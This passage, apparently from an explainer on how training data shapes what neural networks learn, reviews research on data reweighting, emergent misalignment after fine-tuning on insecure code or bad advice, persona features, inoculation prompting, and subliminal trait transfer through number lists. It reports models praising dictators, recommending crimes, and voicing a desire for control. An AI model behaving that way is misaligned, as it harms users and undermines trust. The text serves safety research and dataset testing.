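All 100 models learned to compare counts when the training data included more almost-nested strings, and more models than before learned nesting when it included more almost-equal strings. Both rules reject every string of either type, so the added examples gave no direct evidence for one rule over the other. In the earlier XOR example, the remedy was to add data on which the wrong rule fails, but here changing how often certain strings appeared was enough to change which rule the networks learned.

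The measured LLCs only partly agree with the explanation. Almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left the counting solution nearly unchanged, as intended. Almost-equal strings lowered the LLC of both solutions, especially nesting. They still favoured nesting, but by making it simpler rather than by making counting more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the amounts added may have been too large for the theory, which assumes small changes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the method's choice of data than for its explanation of why that choice works.

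It also required models that already implemented each rule, so a developer who wants a network to learn a rule that no available model has learned would have to specify the target another way.

### A test on biased reward models

One option is to specify the target with a benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) does this for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, with one in each pair labelled better. In public datasets, the longer response is labelled better 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models amplify this mild tendency into a strong bias towards longer responses.

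RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests whether they rely on style by pairing good and bad responses in different styles. In the Easy part, the good response is longer or has more formatting. In the Normal part, the styles match. The Hard part is a correlation shift because the bad response has the more elaborate style, so a model that prefers elaborate style would choose the wrong response.

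The researchers started with 74,508 training pairs and a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They estimated how each pair affected the average loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. They aimed to raise the loss on Easy, lower it on Hard and lower it slightly on Normal. They used the pseudo-inverse to convert this target into a weight for each training pair, then retrained the model with those weights. In a second version, they set three targets for each of five subjects, 15 in total. The table gives average accuracies over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

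| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, about as much as the best published result for a comparable method. Accuracy on Easy fell by almost the same amount, so the model became less biased without becoming more accurate overall. On chat questions, accuracy went from 90.5% on Easy and 29.9% on Hard to about 66% on both, as you would expect if style no longer mattered. On programming questions, the scores hardly changed.

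One severe side effect was that accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy version of questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A good response answers these questions. The researchers traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was labelled better than a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on Hard. With fifteen targets, the fall was only 1.7 points, but the score on RewardBench 2 fell more.

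Without any new susceptibilities, the weights also raised accuracy on Hard for other models, by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. The weights thus seem to capture something about the data that models of one family share.

The test's main weakness is that it used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure success. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, since the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. Calculating the weights from half of the RM-Bench questions and testing on the other half would show whether the gain extends to new questions. The study is evidence that susceptibilities can guide the choice of data for a large model, but it doesn't show that they can control the model's internal structure, because it measured benchmark losses rather than the complexity of particular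 components.

### Limits of the method

The theory describes very small shifts, but useful interventions are large. In the reward-model study, the prescribed changes in the losses were about as large as the losses. With three targets, 5.3% of the training pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the "better" and "worse" labels on those pairs. Wang and colleagues say that the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding. They had to try several strengths to find a suitable one.

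Inverting the response matrix can also magnify measurement errors. If the true response to a probe is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, this small error halves the prescribed amount. Wang and colleagues note that a standard correction exists but did not use it.

Sampling is expensive. Baker and colleagues report that measuring every attention head at a single point in training costs around $2,000 for a model with 410 million weights and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. The reward-model study needed about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target required another full training run. Reusing weights from a smaller model of the same family would reduce the cost.

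The results may also depend on the sampler's step size, its noise and how strongly it pulls the weights back to their starting point. Baker and colleagues describe the effect of these settings on susceptibilities as poorly understood, and Hitchcock and colleagues did not test it systematically. It is somewhat reassuring that the measurements identified the grids that speed up learning, since meaningless measurements would be unlikely to do so. In the Ising example, however, a real wall can become undetectable at the wrong temperature.

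Most of the evidence about internal structure comes from models with at most 15 million weights. Baker and colleagues don't expect a simple split into modes to be enough for larger models, which respond to more complex patterns. Murfet is an author of every study described here except the one on physical data, so replication by unrelated groups would be valuable.

Patterning relies on the hypothesis that ordinary training favours the solutions that are probable under the posterior. Wang and Murfet tested this indirectly by calculating interventions from the posterior and then retraining the networks in the usual way. The results moved in the predicted direction, but this doesn't show that training and the posterior agree in general. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of learning that, without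 regularisation, can enter a non-equilibrium regime where the ordinary theory of small responses no longer applies and the susceptibility is not well defined. The samplers in the network studies avoid this problem by pulling the weights back towards their trained values, but that pull is part of the measurement, not of the training that produced the network.

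## Predicting how far a narrow change in the training data spreads

Patterning starts with a desired change in a network and looks for data that would produce it. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually have the opposite problem. They have a few thousand examples of one task and need to know what else training on them will change. Like the shelter photos, the examples fit many distributions. A set of programs with security flaws could be a sample of code by careless programmers, or of replies from an assistant willing to harm its users. The fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions are evidence of which distribution it has generalised to.

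### Insecure code and its control

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the training requests said the insecure code was for a computer security course, and the broad change largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

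The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions are asked, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the stated reason could matter so much. Suppose one author in a thousand is malicious. Malicious authors put an unannounced security flaw in half of their programs, and other authors do so in 1%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that its author is malicious by 50, so the probability is 71% after two programs and over 99% after three. But if the user asks for a flaw, both kinds of author supply one, and the probability stays at one in a thousand.

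Nadaf calls this the inference account and contrasts it with an accumulation account, in which the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. Training is certainly not exact inference. If it were, 6,000 examples would leave almost no doubt about the author, and we would expect malicious answers more than 6% of the time.

Training examples can have broad effects without showing harmful behaviour. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on outdated names for birds led a model to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a search for many more such datasets, using a model with 1.7 billion weights. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets had the intended side effect in all five. This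 was true of 84% of the datasets whose side effect auditors could pick from a list, but only 53% of those whose side effect no auditor identified correctly. The side effects that are hardest to foresee therefore seem to depend more on the model.

### How reliably the effect appears

The largest replication found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but not in most other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. The copies control for the slight weakening of safety training that almost any fine-tuning can cause. Only two of the 12 were significantly more misaligned than their copies in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

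A large model isn't always required, though. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had already fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on bad advice instead of code and found that 40% of its sampled answers were misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that became broadly misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task with no statistically significant misalignment. Stopping training early takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so a developer who relies on early stopping should test the chosen checkpoint on new questions.

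Other results suggest that a single misalignment rate is a poor summary. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a model on the same insecure code. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect reversed repeatedly. Since the dataset didn't change, the reversals came from the state of the model before fine-tuning.

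### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the weights that produces the effect, and found that a rank-1 update to one matrix was enough. Such an update is a single outer product, like one stored association in the earlier example with cats and dogs. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, it has 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. A change this small can push the model's activations in one direction on many kinds of input, but it can't hold thousands of separate facts about code or medicine.

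They then compared models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. The resulting directions were similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Adding the direction to a model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing the direction reduced misalignment.

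Soligo and colleagues trained a model to learn only the narrow behaviour by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. But the broad solution reached a lower loss for a weight change of the same size, and random noise in the weights damaged it less. This fits the preference for simpler solutions described earlier. "Always give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", at least for a model that already represents bad advice in general.

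In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a better-aligned solution without such a penalty by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong example with a training loss as low as the original solution's. This is weak support, because a limited search can miss solutions.

### The persona account

To find out what the broad solution consists of, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder that splits GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the answers changed.

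The feature with the strongest effect was named the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so strengthening their features lowers the loss when the model is fine-tuned on such advice. The model then also picks up the characters' other habits. In support of this explanation, they found that reinforcement learning has the same effect. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for each answer, which is too little information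 to describe a new personality, so the personality was probably there already.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Soligo and colleagues explain why training tends to produce a broad change, and Wang and colleagues explain why such a change is possible. They differ over how many kinds of misalignment there are. A single shared direction suggests one, but Wang and colleagues found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features. For instance, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

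Nadaf tested the persona account by looking for persona directions in a model's activations before any fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on identical responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations between the two runs was similar across four unrelated subjects. When he removed the directions given by these differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

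However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the result shows that both kinds of bad advice depend on these directions. It does not show that blocking them separates one kind from the other. Nadaf's models also did not reproduce the original contrast in their answers. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

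In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute both the shared direction and the persona. In one model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. On average, data written as code caused about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice. The shared direction may therefore be specific to datasets written as advice, the kind that Soligo and colleagues mainly compared.

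Their argument against the persona explanation is less convincing. After fine-tuning, the models' answers were worse on prompts closer to the training data, whereas instructing the models to act evil produced no such pattern on average (a correlation of −0.08). But the four models differed widely, and in one of them the correlation under the evil instruction was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning. A persona also doesn't have to be equally active on every prompt. If fine-tuning strengthened a persona most on prompts near the training data, we would expect worse answers there.

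### Naming the behaviour in the training prompt

If the security course changed what the model learned from insecure code, developers could add such a context deliberately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) call this *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead had the opposite result.

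The likely reason is that training only changes what the model doesn't already predict. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that choice falls from 2.30 to 0.11 before training begins, so the model has little left to learn about answering in Spanish. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more likely, so the model still has to learn them.

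The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding an instruction that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. An instruction that described the assistant as writing code, but didn't mention flaws, did not help, so the effect depends on the instruction's meaning and not just on the presence of extra text.

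Tan and colleagues confirmed this by teaching a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well, for reasons they couldn't explain.

Inoculation mainly changes when a behaviour appears, and has less effect on whether the model has learned it. Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers to some test prompts about writing code. The instruction also has to elicit the behaviour, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to misbehave often didn't, perhaps because the models refused them.

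### Traits carried by unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from training data in which a reader would see no sign of it, unlike the odd code or the strange taste in music in the earlier examples. They called this subliminal learning. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and have it write lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a plain list of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining lists then names owls as its favourite animal more often.

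Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for students that start from the same weights as the teacher. Let δ be the small weight change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs for some input change with each weight. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by

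ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst leaves that direction unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the argument fails.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that a trait passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same weights. They think the link between owls and particular numbers is an accident of those weights. When they added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened a meaningful link, such as one between cats and the number nine.

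Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start between teacher and student helps subliminal learning a great deal but isn't necessary. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal among the students that beat every control student.

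| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. These frequencies are easy to count, but a reader wouldn't recognise a love of owls in them. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only these frequencies. In Pythia, the random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect. In OLMo, another family of models, they kept only 5% to 36%, so the rest presumably depended on the order of the numbers or on the prompts.

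The effect of a dataset therefore depends on the model trained on it. In the same study, some pretraining checkpoints were good at passing on a preference but poor at picking one up, so the same list of numbers could change a later checkpoint much more than an earlier one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's own.

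Examining the weights may reveal an acquired trait better than reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the trait by comparing the student model's weight update with directions that stand for words in the original model. Most of these studies used harmless preferences as traits, and Tang and colleagues warn that larger, instruction-tuned models may behave differently.

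### Changing the pretraining data

If fine-tuning strengthens characters that a model learned in pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change which characters are available to strengthen. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one version, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

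The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
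|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, and their effect carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had no effect in those situations, perhaps because the web already contains many stories about dangerous AI.

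All the models then went through the same later training on instructions and preferences. Afterwards, when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and the model trained on them ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

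Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of pretraining, or even the last 1%, gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. The treatment also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

The test is limited because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and a model could learn from the documents which option an AI is supposed to pick. The researchers also trained each version only once because of the cost. Still, the difference between 40% and 6% on other situations is large and shows that a small share of the pretraining text can change how a model completes the sentence "As an AI assistant, I would".

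### Forecasts before training

Developers would prefer to know about side effects before they train. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure significantly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, such as flattery and deception.

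Each forecaster's score was its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher number to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict the effect on themselves did slightly worse than guessing.

A more structured method scored 0.80 on new datasets and on models stronger than any used to develop it. An AI auditor searches the dataset and writes a report, and a model is then prompted to use the report to rate how strongly the data push towards each failure. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model already shows it before training on the dataset. The formula relies mostly on the highest rating for any failure, so the best predictor of a particular failure was whether the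 data pushed strongly towards misbehaviour of any kind, as the persona account would suggest.

The forecasts are for multiple-choice answers after training on 1,000 examples. When the researchers used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear. A method based on reading the data would presumably also miss a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

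Other forecasts use the model's internal numbers. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that lay farther away, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That is much stronger than most of the links between distance and error described earlier. But Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best, both of which make a correlation look stronger. When they only reworded a prompt or added a random token to it, distance predicted almost nothing, even though the answers changed a lot.

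Nadaf calculated whether the first step of training would make misaligned answers to each test question more probable. This predicted how the probabilities had changed after up to 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of that correlation arose because the answers to some questions shift more easily than others, whatever the training data. The method is therefore better at identifying vulnerable questions than dangerous datasets.

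Wang and colleagues' persona feature can serve as a warning soon after training. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's answers still looked normal. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject.

### A check for a fine-tuning dataset

Suppose an insurance company wants to fine-tune a chatbot on 5,000 letters that reject claims for vets' bills. The letters could be a sample of correct decisions under a strict policy, or of replies by someone who dislikes customers. None of the forecasts of how the training will affect the chatbot's other replies is reliable enough to replace a trial run, but the company can afford a small trial.

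1. Write down what the model should learn and what should stay the same, such as its honesty and its advice on health. Have another model read the letters and list what else they might teach.
2. Make a control dataset with the same claims, format and length of reply, but with decisions that are clearly fair. Length matters because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that an apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for it.
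3. Fine-tune the exact model that the company will use on each dataset, at least twice with different random seeds, and save checkpoints along the way. Results from another model, or even an earlier checkpoint of the same one, may not carry over.
4. Ask all the versions several hundred different questions, some close to insurance and some far from it. Put some of them in the format of the training letters, since a behaviour may appear only there. Score several kinds of misbehaviour separately, and record incoherent answers as such.
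5. Compare the two datasets, not just the model before and after. If 300 different questions produce no misaligned answer, the rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. Asking one question 300 times would not support that conclusion.
6. If the letters do cause a broader change, try an earlier checkpoint, add the reason for each rejection, or name the unwanted attitude in the training prompts. Then repeat the test with new questions, including some that resemble those prompts.
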